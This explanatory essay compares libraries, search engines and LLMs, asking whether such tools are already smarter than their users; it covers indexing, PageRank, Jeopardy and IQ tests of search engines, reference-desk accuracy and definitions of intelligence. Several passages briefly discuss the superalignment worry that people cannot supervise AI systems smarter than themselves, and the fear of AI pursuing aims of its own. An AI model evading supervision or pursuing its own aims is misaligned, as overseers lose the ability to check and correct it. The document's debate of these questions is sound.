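# Whether libraries and search engines are already smarter than their users, and what follows for large language models

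## What does it mean to call a library smarter than its reader?

Libraries, databases and search engines help people find what other people have written. They do this far better than their users could alone, since no reader remembers what a large library holds and nobody could look through the web by hand. Writers on artificial intelligence often compare these tools with large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On the continuity view, LLMs differ from libraries and search engines only in degree, so people can expect to live with them much as they have lived with the older tools. On the break view, a program that composes answers, solves new problems and acts on its own differs from a library in kind, so experience with libraries is a poor guide to it. People on both sides do not always mean the same thing by "smart".

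An ordinary reference question shows the difficulty. A reader asked the Seattle Public Library why head hair keeps growing when leg hairs and eyebrows stop. The librarian's reply, published in the library's *August Question of the Month* (2011), drew on "Human Head Hair Is Not Fur", a 2004 article in the journal *Evolutionary Anthropology*. The librarian explained that head hair has the same anatomy as other hair but keeps growing, and that when transplanted elsewhere on the body, it grows longer than the hair native to that area.

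The reader could not have answered this alone, so in that sense the library did better. It is harder to say what in the library was smart. The explanation came from two researchers who had probably never heard of the reader. The librarian understood the question and found the article, but may have known nothing about hair beforehand. "We don't know everything," a New York Public Library librarian told NPR (2015), adding that the staff can always point people in the right direction. An old question card from the same library, which WPSU (2014) reprinted, gives the life span of an eyelash as 150 days and names its source, *Your Hair & Its Care*. In both cases the reader got an answer and the title of a work that anyone could check.

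### The four tools

In this comparison, a library is a collection together with its catalogue, the ordered list of descriptions people use to find things in it. The reader searches by author, title or subject and gets descriptions of books. The catalogue record for a children's book by Young (2014), *How do hair and nails grow?*, lists its publisher, length (24 pages), height, series and chapter headings, and includes a sentence or two from the publisher about the contents. The reader still has to fetch the book to learn how hair grows.

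A database holds records that all have the same fields, and it takes queries in a formal language. A query for every article from 2004 with "hair" in its title returns exactly the records that fit. If the query contains a spelling mistake, the result is probably empty. Most library catalogues are now databases of this kind, so libraries and databases overlap.

A search engine takes loose words and returns a ranked list of documents. One program crawls the web from link to link and copies what it finds, a second indexes which words occur where, and a third orders the matching pages by how useful they are likely to be. Google's founders wanted to use the links that lead to a page as a sign of its worth. As Donald MacKenzie explains in the London Review of Books (2025), looking at the page itself doesn't reveal those links. The crawler has to visit the sites that link to it, and no one knows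 beforehand which sites those are, so the founders had to index more or less the whole web. Even so, the search engine only lists pages that other people have already put on the web.

An LLM takes in text and gives back new text. Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, describes it as a probability model of sequences of symbols. Write a text as a row of small pieces, x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. The model gives a probability

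p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

to each piece that might come next, given the pieces before it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, taken over an enormous body of text, is as large as possible. The user's prompt then supplies the opening pieces, and the reply is a sample from the model's distribution over what could follow. Because the model treats contexts that look different as similar, it can respond sensibly to a prompt that occurs nowhere in its training text, where a database would return nothing. Developers usually go on to train the model on people's ratings and on tasks, which shifts it away from simply matching the text it started with. Many LLMs now also run as agents, systems that choose and carry out steps towards a goal.

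An LLM asked the question about hair returns a few paragraphs that may not match any existing document and may not name the 2004 article.

### Where the comparison comes from

The best-known source is Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley. In July 2022 she published an essay in the *Wall Street Journal*, "What AI Still Doesn't Know How to Do", which Irving Wladawsky-Berger quotes at length on his blog. People were then asking whether the language models GPT-3 and LaMDA were really smart or only good at double-talk, which Gopnik thought was the wrong question. She wrote that asking whether GPT-3 is intelligent is like asking whether her university's library is intelligent, or whether Google knows the things that a search turns up. She called all of these "cultural technologies", meaning tools such as writing, print and libraries that pass on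 what other people have learned. She thought such tools could be very powerful "for good or ill", and credited print with helping to bring about both the industrial revolution and liberal democracy.

The essay also reports an experiment in which Gopnik's team showed four-year-olds on-screen machines that lit up when certain combinations of virtual blocks were placed on them. After a few attempts, the children could say how to light each machine. The researchers then gave GPT-3 and other models a written script of the events the children had seen and asked them the same questions. GPT-3 did badly, and Gopnik's explanation was that nobody whose writing was in the training text had ever seen these machines. This supports the comparison, because a library can't help with something no one has written about either. But the experiment tested the models of 2022 and a better model could overturn the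 result, though her point about categories doesn't depend on test scores.

Gopnik has kept to this position. In her 2025 essay "Stone Soup AI", which Willison (2025) excerpts, she adds pictures and Wikipedia to the list. That same year, she and three others published *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* in *Science*.

The comparison matters partly because it bears on the fear that "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us", as OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) put it. Developers steer a model partly by having people judge its outputs and rewarding the ones they approve of, and this stops working when people can no longer tell a good output from a bad one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, chapter *IIIc. Superalignment*, pictures first graders trying to supervise people with several doctorates. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong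 generalization* tested a small version of the problem by having a model at the level of GPT-2 supervise the much stronger GPT-4. GPT-4 then performed at close to the level of GPT-3.5, so the weak supervisor drew out much of GPT-4's ability, but not all of it.

The fear comes from the thought that people have never had to supervise anything smarter than themselves. Someone who has just used a library or Google may doubt that.

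### The two arguments

The doubt takes two forms, and people often run them together. The first is the "neither is smart" argument:

1. A library is not smart.
2. LLMs are like libraries.
3. So LLMs are not smart either.

The second is the "we have managed before" argument:

1. Libraries and search engines are already smarter than the people who use them.
2. People have relied on them for a long time, and this has gone well enough.
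3. LLMs are like libraries and search engines.
4. So LLMs that are smarter than their users are nothing new, and people can manage them too.

Both arguments depend on LLMs being like libraries. But one also depends on libraries being smarter than their readers, and the other on libraries not being smart at all. These claims contradict each other, so anyone who accepts both arguments has changed the meaning of "smart" between them.

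"Smart" can mean different things in the two arguments as long as the meanings stay separate. Suppose that in the first argument it means having understanding and aims of one's own, and in the second it means doing better than the user at a bounded task, one with a fixed kind of input and a clear test of success. A library is then smart only in the second sense, so the contradiction disappears. But the two conclusions no longer answer the same fear. OpenAI's concern was that people could not judge the work of a system that outdoes them. The first argument does little for that concern, because a system with no understanding or aims could still write a program too long and strange for its user to check. The second argument doesn't help with the fear that an AI system will pursue aims of its own, because libraries have never had aims.

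A more careful defender could offer the arguments as alternatives, claiming that LLMs bring nothing new whether or not a library counts as smart. This avoids the contradiction, and it may be what people have in mind when they switch from one argument to the other. But it depends entirely on LLMs being like libraries in two respects. For the first argument, LLMs must share whatever makes a library unintelligent, presumably that everything in it came from human authors. For the second, they must share whatever made libraries safe to rely on, such as the title on the librarian's card. An LLM could easily be like a library in one of these ways but not the other.

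### Who makes them

Shalizi, a statistician, gives the bluntest defence of the "neither is smart" argument. He writes that worrying about LLMs growing into uncontrollable intelligences makes about as much sense as nightmares about "card catalogs going feral". In his view, an LLM has no beliefs, desires or intentions, and a prompt that tells it to be an agent only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. He may well be right about the model, but his argument is less conclusive once a company has connected the model to a web browser or a payment system, where such text can book a flight or delete a file. Henry Farrell and Shalizi have since restated the position in *AI as Social Technology*, calling it a "category error" to treat large models as early versions of agents with motives of their own.

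Gopnik's version differs slightly from the first argument because she rejects the question instead of answering no. If intelligence is the wrong category for a library, then "a library is not intelligent" is true only in the way that "the number seven is not heavy" is true.

The "we have managed before" argument mostly appears in passing, and often only in part. Kevin Kelly writes on his website, The Technium, that a pocket calculator is "a genius in math", which is close to the first premise, but he takes the argument no further. A writer in The New Republic makes the comparison, saying that what ChatGPT does is "not particularly different" from what people have done with search engines for decades. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closer to the full argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They point out that when a job needs superhuman speed, as in running a nuclear reactor,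 engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people control the overall system. But they would not accept the first premise as stated, because they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who are using AI. Yann LeCun, long Meta's chief AI scientist, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing AI to employees instead of tools. In remarks reported by Entrepreneur, he said that people will be the boss of superintelligent systems and that he likes working with people who are smarter than he is.

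The fullest early version of this claim is in Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of an organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One part, which a reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, starts from the observation that Google Maps is "far more intelligent than I am when it comes to planning routes". Nobody fears Google Maps, and Karnofsky's explanation is that it is a tool rather than an agent. A tool calculates which action would score best on some measure and shows the user the result, whereas an agent goes on to take that action. Google Maps displays the best-scoring route, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software worked this way, including Google Search, and that a far more general AI could too.

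So his case rests on a reason as well as a good record so far. He thinks things have gone well because a person looks at the result before anything happens. Several commenters on the repost agreed that tools were safer but doubted that this would help. They expected people to build agents anyway because agents are faster and more useful, and that forecast has held up rather well.

Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, makes a related argument that avoids the contradiction. He points out that people already live among systems no single mind can grasp, such as markets, bureaucracies and democracy. A maker of car batteries need not know how lithium is mined, because the price conveys the information the maker needs. Farrell says outright that none of these systems is intelligent, and he groups LLMs with them. They exceed us without being smart, so he doesn't need to use "smart" in two senses.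 He also says that markets and bureaucracies made modern life possible but can look monstrous to someone who has lost a job or been caught in a senseless official procedure. If he is right, the second premise of "we have managed before" is doubtful even for the older systems, at least until someone says for whom things went well.

Whether either argument works depends on which tasks libraries and search engines do better than their users, what "smarter" means when applied to such a tool, and whether LLMs share the features that made these tools safe to rely on.

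## At which tasks do libraries and search engines beat their users?

A reader who wanted to know about hair could open every book in the library, but at ten seconds a book, a million books would take nearly four months without sleep. A catalogue or search engine finds the likely ones in a moment because people have already done most of the work by collecting, describing and indexing the documents and working out how to rank them.

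### Collecting, describing and indexing

Collecting limits every other task, because a catalogue can't lead to a book the library never bought. Librarians choose what to buy, while a search engine's crawler copies nearly everything it can reach, so the search engine's collection is much larger but much less carefully selected.

A cataloguer looks through each book and records its author, its title and a few subject headings from a fixed list. The fixed list matters because authors use different words for the same thing. A book about "tresses" and a book about "the scalp and its care" can both go under "Hair", and a reader who tries that one heading finds them both. The cataloguer spends a few minutes on this, and every later reader benefits. A search engine mostly skips this step and uses a page's own words as its description. This is quick enough to do for billions of pages, but a reader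 who types the wrong synonym may miss the right page.

An index turns the collection round. A document is a list of words, while an inverted index lists, for each word, the documents that contain it. Take three very short documents:

1. Head hair keeps growing
2. Leg hair stops growing
3. Hair dye for grey hair

Part of their inverted index looks like this:

| Word | Documents |
|---|---|
| dye | 3 |
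| growing | 1, 2 |
| hair | 1, 2, 3 (twice) |
| head | 1 |
| leg | 2 |

For the query "head hair growing", the program looks up three rows without opening any documents. Only document 1 appears in all three. With a billion documents the rows get longer, but the program still reads only the rows for the words in the query, which accounts for most of its speed.

Long rows bring a problem of their own, because millions of pages may contain all the words and the user will look at about ten. A standard way to put the best pages first is to give each word a weight that depends on how rare it is:

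weight of a word = ln(N / n)

Here N is the number of documents in the collection, n is the number that contain the word, and ln is the natural logarithm. To score a document, the program multiplies each query word's weight by the number of times the word occurs in the document, and adds up the results. In the example, "head" has a weight of ln(3/1) = 1.099, "growing" has ln(3/2) = 0.405, and "hair" has ln(3/3) = 0. Document 1 scores 1.099 + 0.405 + 0 = 1.504, and document 2 scores 0.405. Document 3 scores 0, even though it mentions hair twice. Every document mentions hair, so the word doesn't help to tell them apart.

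Engineers refine the score, for example by adjusting for document length, but it still measures word overlap. A reader who types "scalp" gets no results from this index, even though document 1 is about the scalp. Document 1 may also score high even though it doesn't explain why head hair keeps growing.

### Ranking by links

Word counts can't distinguish a careful page from a careless one that uses the same words, and anyone can inflate them by repeating a word. PageRank, the method Google's founders built on the links they had collected, treats a link as a recommendation and gives it more weight if it comes from a page that many others link to.

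Write PR(p) for the score of page p, N for the number of pages, and L(q) for the number of links on page q. Then

PR(p) = 0.15/N + 0.85 × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

where the sum runs over all the pages q that link to p. Each page, in other words, divides its own score equally among the pages it links to. The formula also describes an aimless reader who follows a random link 85% of the time and jumps to a random page the other 15%. PR(p) is the share of time this reader spends on page p in the long run.

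Suppose four pages about hair each start with a score of 0.25. A museum's page and an anatomy department's page link to each other. A barber's page links to the museum. A blog links to both the museum and the barber, and no page links to the blog. In the first round of applying the formula, the museum gets all of the anatomy department's 0.25, all of the barber's 0.25 and half of the blog's, so its new score is 0.0375 + 0.85 × 0.625 = 0.569. As the formula is repeated, the scores rise and fall for a few dozen rounds and then settle.

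| Page | Links to it | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum | 3 | 0.250 | 0.569 | 0.388 | 0.471 |
| Anatomy department | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.521 | 0.438 |
| Barber | 1 | 0.250 | 0.144 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| Blog | 0 | 0.250 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.038 |

The anatomy department and the barber each have one incoming link, but the anatomy department gets about eight times the barber's score because its link comes from the museum, while the barber's comes from a blog that nobody links to. A search engine combines a score like this with the word score, so that a famous page about football doesn't come first for a query about hair.

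In this example, the owners of the sites decided what to link to, mostly for the sake of their own visitors, and the formula added up those decisions to score the museum. On the real web, it adds up the decisions of millions of people, many of whom know far more about their subject than the person searching, though it also counts links made only to raise a page's ranking. Google's programmers chose the 0.85 and the rule for dividing scores, but they didn't need to know anything about hair. So when a search engine puts a good page first, the user is being compared with many other people as well as a machine. A library works in a similar way, since its shelves and headings reflect the judgments of generations of authors, publishers and cataloguers.

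### Search engines on a quiz show

In January 2011, shortly before IBM's Watson computer played two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, Stephen Wolfram's *Jeopardy, IBM, and Wolfram|Alpha* tested ordinary search engines on the show's clues. Wolfram is a physicist whose company runs Wolfram|Alpha, a website that computes answers from curated data. His staff drew clues at random from the 200,000 or so that had aired, typed each one into the engines, and ignored websites about the show itself.

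When search engines were tested on Jeopardy clues, the right answer appeared somewhere in the titles and snippets on Google's first page of results 69% of the time, compared with 68% for Ask, 63% for Bing and 23% for Wikipedia's own search, according to destinyland's Slashdot post *Google Would Beat Bing At Jeopardy, Says Wolfram*. The same post reports that an average contestant gets 60% of answers right, and Ken Jennings, the show's most successful player, 79%. In the same test, the top document contained the answer 66% of the time for Google, 65% for Bing and 29% for Wikipedia, according to Computerwoche's *IBM's Watson makes it official -- humanity is toast*.

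Several people who commented on Wolfram's post thought there must be a mistake, because Bing seemed to do better with its top result alone than with the whole page of results. The employee who had run the test replied that the results-page count covers only the titles and short snippets a searcher sees without clicking. The top-document count covers the full page that the first result links to. A long page can easily contain an answer that its snippet leaves out.

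Someone who already knew the answer could have spotted it on Google's results page 69% of the time, but Google itself didn't answer any questions in either count. Wolfram also tried the simplest way to get an answer out of a search engine, which was to take the title of the first hit. This worked about 20% of the time with the best engines. A contestant has to give one correct answer within seconds, so the fair comparison is between Google's 20% and the contestant's 60%. The 69% should be compared with the share of answers that are somewhere in a contestant's memory, which nobody has measured. The human figures are also flawed, because contestants choose when to press the buzzer and presumably hold back when they have no idea.

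In *If Google Played Jeopardy*, McGee took the numbers at face value and still found Jennings well ahead of every search engine. He was right about the order, but the gap is much wider than 79 to 69.

A few weeks later, after Watson had beaten its human opponents, the blog post *Watson vs Google* (2011) ran a second test, putting the clues from one of the televised games through Google. Watson's preferred answer was right for 79% of the clues, counting those on which it hadn't buzzed. Google had the right answer in the title or snippet of its first result for 56%, and somewhere in its first ten results for 79%, the same share as Watson. In that game, Watson mostly added the last step, from ten candidate passages to a single answer. MIT Technology Review's *Watson on Jeopardy, Part 2* likewise treated a search engine as Watson's real competitor, ahead of the two champions.

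These clues suit a search engine fairly well because, as a writer in The New Atlantis pointed out, most of them contain specific keywords that go with the right answer. Some don't. A commenter on Wolfram's post recalled a clue that asked for a cross between a candy bar and a Supreme Court justice, and the answer was "Baby Ruth Ginsburg". Nobody had reason to write that phrase before the show's writers made it up, so a search that excludes the *Jeopardy!* websites would probably find no page containing it.

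All these figures describe search engines as they were in 2011. Search engines have since begun to put answers written by LLMs above their links, so they now combine the two things this report compares.

### Search engines on an "IQ" test

Feng Liu and Yong Shi tried to measure search engines and people on a single scale. In 2014 they tested 50 search engines and 150 people, the latter in three groups aged 6, 12 and 18, and they reported the results in *Quantitative Analysis of Whether Machine Intelligence Can Surpass Human Intelligence* (2015). The test has 15 subtests. Some only check whether the test-taker can receive a question or give an answer as text, sound or pictures. Others cover general knowledge ("Which river is the longest in the world?"), translation and calculation. The rest cover what the researchers call innovation, such as picking the odd one out of snake, tree, tiger, dog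 and rabbit, or telling a story that features a rainbow, a panda and a hunter.

A search engine got no credit if its first result didn't contain the right answer or if it took more than three minutes. Each subtest has a score Fᵢ from 0 to 100 and a weight Wᵢ, and the total is the sum of Fᵢ × Wᵢ. The highest possible total is 100, whereas 100 is the average on an ordinary IQ scale. Twenty psychologists set the weights using the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates and then revise them after seeing the group's. The companion paper *A Study on Artificial Intelligence IQ and Standard Intelligent Model* (Liu and Shi, 2015) shows that innovation makes up 65% of the total.

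Google came first among the search engines:

| | Google | Age 6 | Age 12 | Age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (weight 6%) | 75 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| Translation (3%) | 100 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| Calculation (6%) | 100 | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Six innovation subtests (65%) | 0 on each | 25 to 75 | 75 to 100 | 100 on each |
| Total, with input and output (20%) | 26.5 | 55.5 | 84.5 | 97 |

Google matched the eighteen-year-olds on general knowledge and calculation and beat them on translation. It scored zero on innovation, as did the other 49 engines. Its high marks for calculation and translation are probably weak evidence of how well it searches, since Google had a calculator and a translation program built into the search box.

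The team tested a new round of systems in 2016. *Intelligence Quotient and Intelligence Grade of Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Shi and Liu, 2017) reports that Google's total had risen to 47.28, still below the 55.5 that six-year-olds scored in 2014. Nobody had retested the children. The published total isn't broken down by subtest, but a system that scores zero for innovation can get at most 35 under the 2014 weights. If the weights stayed the same, Google must have gained at least 12 points from innovation in two years.

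The totals depend heavily on the weights. Google would overtake the six-year-olds if innovation made up less than a sixth of the total and the other subtests' weights grew in proportion. On the three knowledge subtests alone, with their relative weights unchanged, Google would score 90, the eighteen-year-olds 80 and the six-year-olds 20. The twenty psychologists may have had good reasons for giving innovation 65%, but no experiment could show that this weight is right and 15% is wrong. The list of subtests is just as much a matter of choice. *Three IQs of AI Systems and their Testing Methods* (Liu, Shi and Liu, 2017) added abilities such as telling friends from enemies and disguising one's true intentions.

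The data are also limited. The main subtests had four questions each, worth 25 points apiece. All the human scores are exact multiples of 25, which would be strange for averages over fifty people. The companion paper refers to "3 human subjects" instead of 150 people, so it isn't clear how many people the scores in each column come from.

A more general objection to giving machines IQ tests was already more than ten years old by then. Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, described a program of about 960 lines that took twelve published IQ tests and scored 96.27 on average, close to the human average of 100. The program used keywords to identify the type of question, then applied a rule for that type. For the sequence 3, 6, 12, 24, for instance, it checked whether each number was a fixed multiple of the one before. For questions about the beginnings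 and endings of words, it tried everything in a word list. Sanghi and Dowe had to retype most of the questions into a form the program could handle. For types it couldn't handle, such as pictures, they gave it the score that random guessing would earn. It scored 112.5 on one test and 59 on another, and did worst on tests that relied on language and general knowledge.

Nobody thought the program was intelligent. It was an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester's work, according to *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012). The paper argues that an IQ test samples a few abilities and relies on how abilities correlate in people. A person who is good at number sequences is usually good at other kinds of reasoning too, so a tester can infer something about the rest from the sequences. But a programmer can write a program that does only sequences, and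 there is no natural population of machines in which to look for such correlations.

They add that testers could always pick questions that current machines fail, but the result would be like a CAPTCHA, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. It would distinguish people from that year's machines without measuring intelligence. Liu and Shi's innovation questions are close to being such a test. One is to put eight numbers in order. Any spreadsheet can do this, but a search engine fails because it has no page to return for those particular numbers.

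So the totals of 26.5 and 47.28 are a poor measure of how smart Google was, however we define the word. The separate subtests are more useful because each is close to a bounded task. Search engines did well when the answer was already on a page or a built-in program could work it out, and badly when the answer had to be invented.

### The reference desk

Librarians can turn a library's documents into an answer. To measure how often they answer correctly, researchers have sent people to reference desks with prepared questions, without telling the librarians that it was a test. *Accurate Answers to Reference Queries May Be Provided Less Frequently Than Expected* (Tewell, 2010) describes the best-known of these studies, which Peter Hernon and Charles McClure published in 1986. Library science students posed as ordinary users at 26 American libraries and asked the staff of each 15 questions.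 The librarians answered 241 of the 390 questions correctly, or 62%. Earlier studies had found rates as low as 50%, and from the whole range Hernon and McClure derived the "55 percent rule", that reference librarians correctly answer about 55% of factual and bibliographic questions.

All 26 libraries belonged to a federal programme that supplied them with government publications, and all the answers were in those publications. Each library should therefore have had the right document, and its catalogue should have led to it. In about two thirds of the failures, the librarian gave wrong information. In a fifth, the librarian said "don't know" and offered nothing further, and in another 15%, the librarian said that the library had no source for the answer. Librarians gave 89% of the correct answers within five minutes.

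Librarians disliked the rule, some with good reason. *Alternatives to Deception* (2008), a post on a Princeton librarian's blog, summarizes Andrew Hubbertz's 2005 argument that the studies were more or less bound to produce a middling figure. Researchers threw out test questions that nearly everyone or nearly no one could answer, which left those that librarians got right about half the time. He thought such tests could compare libraries if all of them got the same questions, but could not show how good reference service was overall. The post also objects to the tests as a fraud on the people who staff the desks. Tewell adds that government publications are harder to search than most, and that most questions people ask at a reference desk aren't brief, unusual factual ones.

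Later results support Hubbertz. Agosto and Anderton (2007), in *Whatever happened to "Always Cite the Source?"*, telephoned the 25 largest public library systems in the United States and Canada with five questions that library students had once asked, such as the date of Valentine's Day and the French word for "chiropractor". The libraries answered correctly 93.6% of the time. The paper also mentions a Canadian study in which the rate was only 34.2% for difficult questions about current news. Librarians at the University of Maryland correctly answered 91.72% of real users' questions in online chat, though two fifths of those questions were about the library's own policies and procedures. Radford and Connaway (2013), in *Not Dead Yet!*, looked at quick factual questions in chat and counted only answers that were correct, complete and accompanied by a citation. The share that met this stricter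 standard rose from 78% in 2004–2006 to 90% in 2010.

The rate ranges from 34% to 94% depending on the questions, so 55% doesn't describe libraries in general. But Hubbertz's argument doesn't account for the librarians who said the library had no source when it did. Users with hard questions may not get an answer even when the library has it.

The telephone study also shows where a library clearly beats its users. Denise Agosto and Holly Anderton asked twenty students to rank the five questions by how hard they were to answer from memory, and the population of Montana was hardest by a wide margin. At least 22 of the 25 libraries got it right, but eight of the 25 gave no source for the number. Over all five questions, 69% of the answers came without a source, so a caller often has to trust the librarian. The New York librarian who wrote *Your Hair & Its Care* on the eyelash card was more careful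 than most in recording a source.

### Finding and answering

Search researchers measure success with two ratios. Recall is the share of the relevant documents that a search finds, and precision is the share of the documents it finds that are relevant. Suppose a library has 40 books about hair. A well-read barber might name 10 of them and no other books, for a recall of 25% (10/40) and a precision of 100%. A catalogue search might return 50 books in a second, 36 of them about hair, for a recall of 90% (36/40) and a precision of 72% (36/50). The catalogue has much higher recall, but the barber has higher precision and could cross out the 14 irrelevant books from the catalogue's list.

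Libraries and search engines cover more material than any person could read, miss less of it, and work faster. The same is true of machines at other bounded tasks that involve searching a large set of records. Liu and Shi cite Rob Miller, a computer scientist at MIT, whose examples are keeping track of library loans and finding the cheapest flight. Nobody seriously competes with a machine at these tasks, and calling the machine "smarter than its user" is fair, if generous.

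A long list of search results can look more thorough than it is. In the *Watson vs Google* test, one query returned seven pages carrying essentially the same news agency story, so they were not seven independent sources.

Much can remain to be done after a search, as with the final clue of that televised game show. Contestants had to name an American city whose largest airport is named for a hero of the Second World War and whose second largest is named for a battle in it. Watson's answer was Toronto, which isn't in the United States. The nearest thing to an answer in Google's results was Arizona, which isn't a city. The post's author thought the clue was fairly easy for a person, who can think of the big American cities, keep those with more than one airport, and go through the names. A search engine could have found any one of the facts in a second, but someone still had to decide which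 facts to look up and put them together to get Chicago.

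## Which meanings of "smarter" fit a library or a search engine?

A library or a search engine is smarter than its user if "smarter" means holding more knowledge or doing better at a bounded task. People also use the word for doing well at many tasks, learning new skills quickly, reaching goals in unfamiliar settings, and outwitting an opponent, but none of these meanings fits a library.

### Knowledge and bounded tasks

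In 1921 the psychologist V. A. C. Henmon defined intelligence as "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed". Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter quote him in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) and ask whether a library that contains a lot of knowledge would then be intelligent. They answer that information counts as knowledge only if it is useful for various purposes, and is otherwise just data. By this definition, a library with a good catalogue and plenty of readers holds far more knowledge than any of them, though it would hold none if it were locked and nobody could read its language. Legg and Hutter also don't think knowledge is enough for intelligence.

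Doing better at a bounded task is easier to test, but it is a very low bar. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* points out that if superintelligence simply means exceeding human intelligence, then a basic calculator has it, and dogs arguably have it at catching drug smugglers. A bathroom scale would qualify too, since it measures weight more accurately than its owner can estimate it.

### Many tasks at once

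The philosopher Nick Bostrom wanted a definition of superintelligence that would exclude calculators. In his book *Superintelligence*, which AI Myths quotes, he reserves the word for intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds" in many very general areas of thought. A system must therefore outperform the best people alive, rather than just its user, and do so in many areas rather than at one task. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good had set a higher standard with his "ultraintelligent machine", which would far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. No library or search engine comes close to either standard.

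Kevin Kelly argues in a 2017 essay that "smarter than humans" has no meaning, because intelligence isn't a single quantity like loudness. He describes it as a mixture of many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale. If there were only one scale, scientists should be able to rank parrots, octopuses and gorillas on it, but nobody has evidence of such a ranking. A squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Machines are uneven in the same way. A calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic, and a search engine stores every word on six billion web pages. Yet people don't call Google a superhuman AI, Kelly writes, because they can do many things better than it can.

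Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied in a Princeton CITP blog post, *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. Playing centre field in baseball takes many skills, such as running, throwing, and hitting with accuracy and power. Every major-league centre fielder is still much better at it than Felten, because each beats him at all of those skills. A machine could be more intelligent than people in the same way. Felten expected machines to pass people in one dimension of intelligence after another, so no single date would mark the change.

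Made-up scores show how much each of them gets right. Suppose a search engine scores 90 for memory and 20 for reasoning, and its user scores 30 and 70. With equal weights, the search engine leads by 55 to 50. If reasoning counts twice as much as memory, the user leads by 57 to 43. We can't determine the right weights by studying the search engine or the user. This is Kelly's point, and the IQ-style tests of search engines had the same problem. But a machine that scored 90 and 80 would beat this user whatever the weights.

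A commenter on Felten's post objected that people know what a centre fielder has to do and can measure it, whereas nobody understands the components of intelligence as well. That is fair, but many worries about AI concern only particular abilities. Someone who fears that a machine will break into a bank's computers needs to know how well it finds flaws in software, not how well it comforts a child.

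Kelly also expected that a mind that did everything would, like a Swiss army knife, do none of it very well. LLMs have not followed this pattern so far. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The same two models took the top two places for factual knowledge and for hard physics problems, and Astra came first in building interactive 3D scenes and in a trial test of robotics. These rankings compare models only with one another, not with people or specialized programs. Still, an LLM that is good at one thing tends to be good at others, and the same is true of people.

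### Learning a new skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet distinguishes skill, or how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which he defines as "skill-acquisition efficiency". By this definition, even a long list of high scores would not count as intelligence. If two people reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after ten hands and the other after ten thousand, the first has shown more intelligence. Chollet's measure accounts for what the system already knew (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience), and how far the new task was from anything that it or its developers had met (the generalization difficulty).

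He argues that developers can produce skill without intelligence by building in the answers. When an engineer solves an IQ puzzle and writes the solution down as a program, the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. Developers can also supply endless practice. A table could list millions of situations in a video game, with the right button for each, and handle a new situation like the most similar one on the list. With enough entries, it could play superbly but would be useless at every other game. OpenAI Five beat top human players at the game Dota 2 after learning from 45,000 years' worth of play. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably.

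By this standard, a library has no intelligence, though it has a good deal of skill that its cataloguers put there. After it buys a book about hair, it can answer more questions about hair, but it can't learn a new kind of task any faster. The same is true of a search engine that has just indexed another billion pages.

In 2019 Chollet thought the neural networks of the day were much like the table of game situations. He proposed a test, now called ARC-AGI, that such a table ought to fail. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules.

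*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (June 2026) argued that a system could outdo an educated adult on knowledge and still score near the bottom on novel reasoning. It noted that the best competition entry of 2025 had reached only 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Scores have risen very fast since then. The winner in December 2026 scored 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). On ARC-AGI-3, Faisal reports 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra under standard conditions, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it selects. When the surrounding software also preserved Astra's reasoning from one move to the next, Astra scored 100%.

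People can solve all of these games too, but often with more moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

Such results are hard to explain as retrieval. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 without internet access. Its agents tried a few moves at a time and kept files of the rules they had confirmed and the ideas they had ruled out. Nobody had trained the model on the test games, so everything it learned about them was in its notes and its context window.

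How intelligent GPT-6 Astra is in Chollet's sense depends on what counts as experience. Within a game, it usually needed fewer moves than a typical person, but before its first game it had trained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. If all that text counts, it is a much less efficient learner than a child.

There are also doubts about the test. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a model that produces the right grid on the oldest version, where scores are now close to the maximum, has learned the rule well enough to use it on closely related problems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the possibility that ARC-AGI measures skill at one class of puzzle. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus found the ARC-AGI-3 result "great and impressive" but no proof of general intelligence, and he thought the key question was how robust the ability is.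 His praise, though partial, is notable because he has criticized language models for years.

### Reaching goals in many environments

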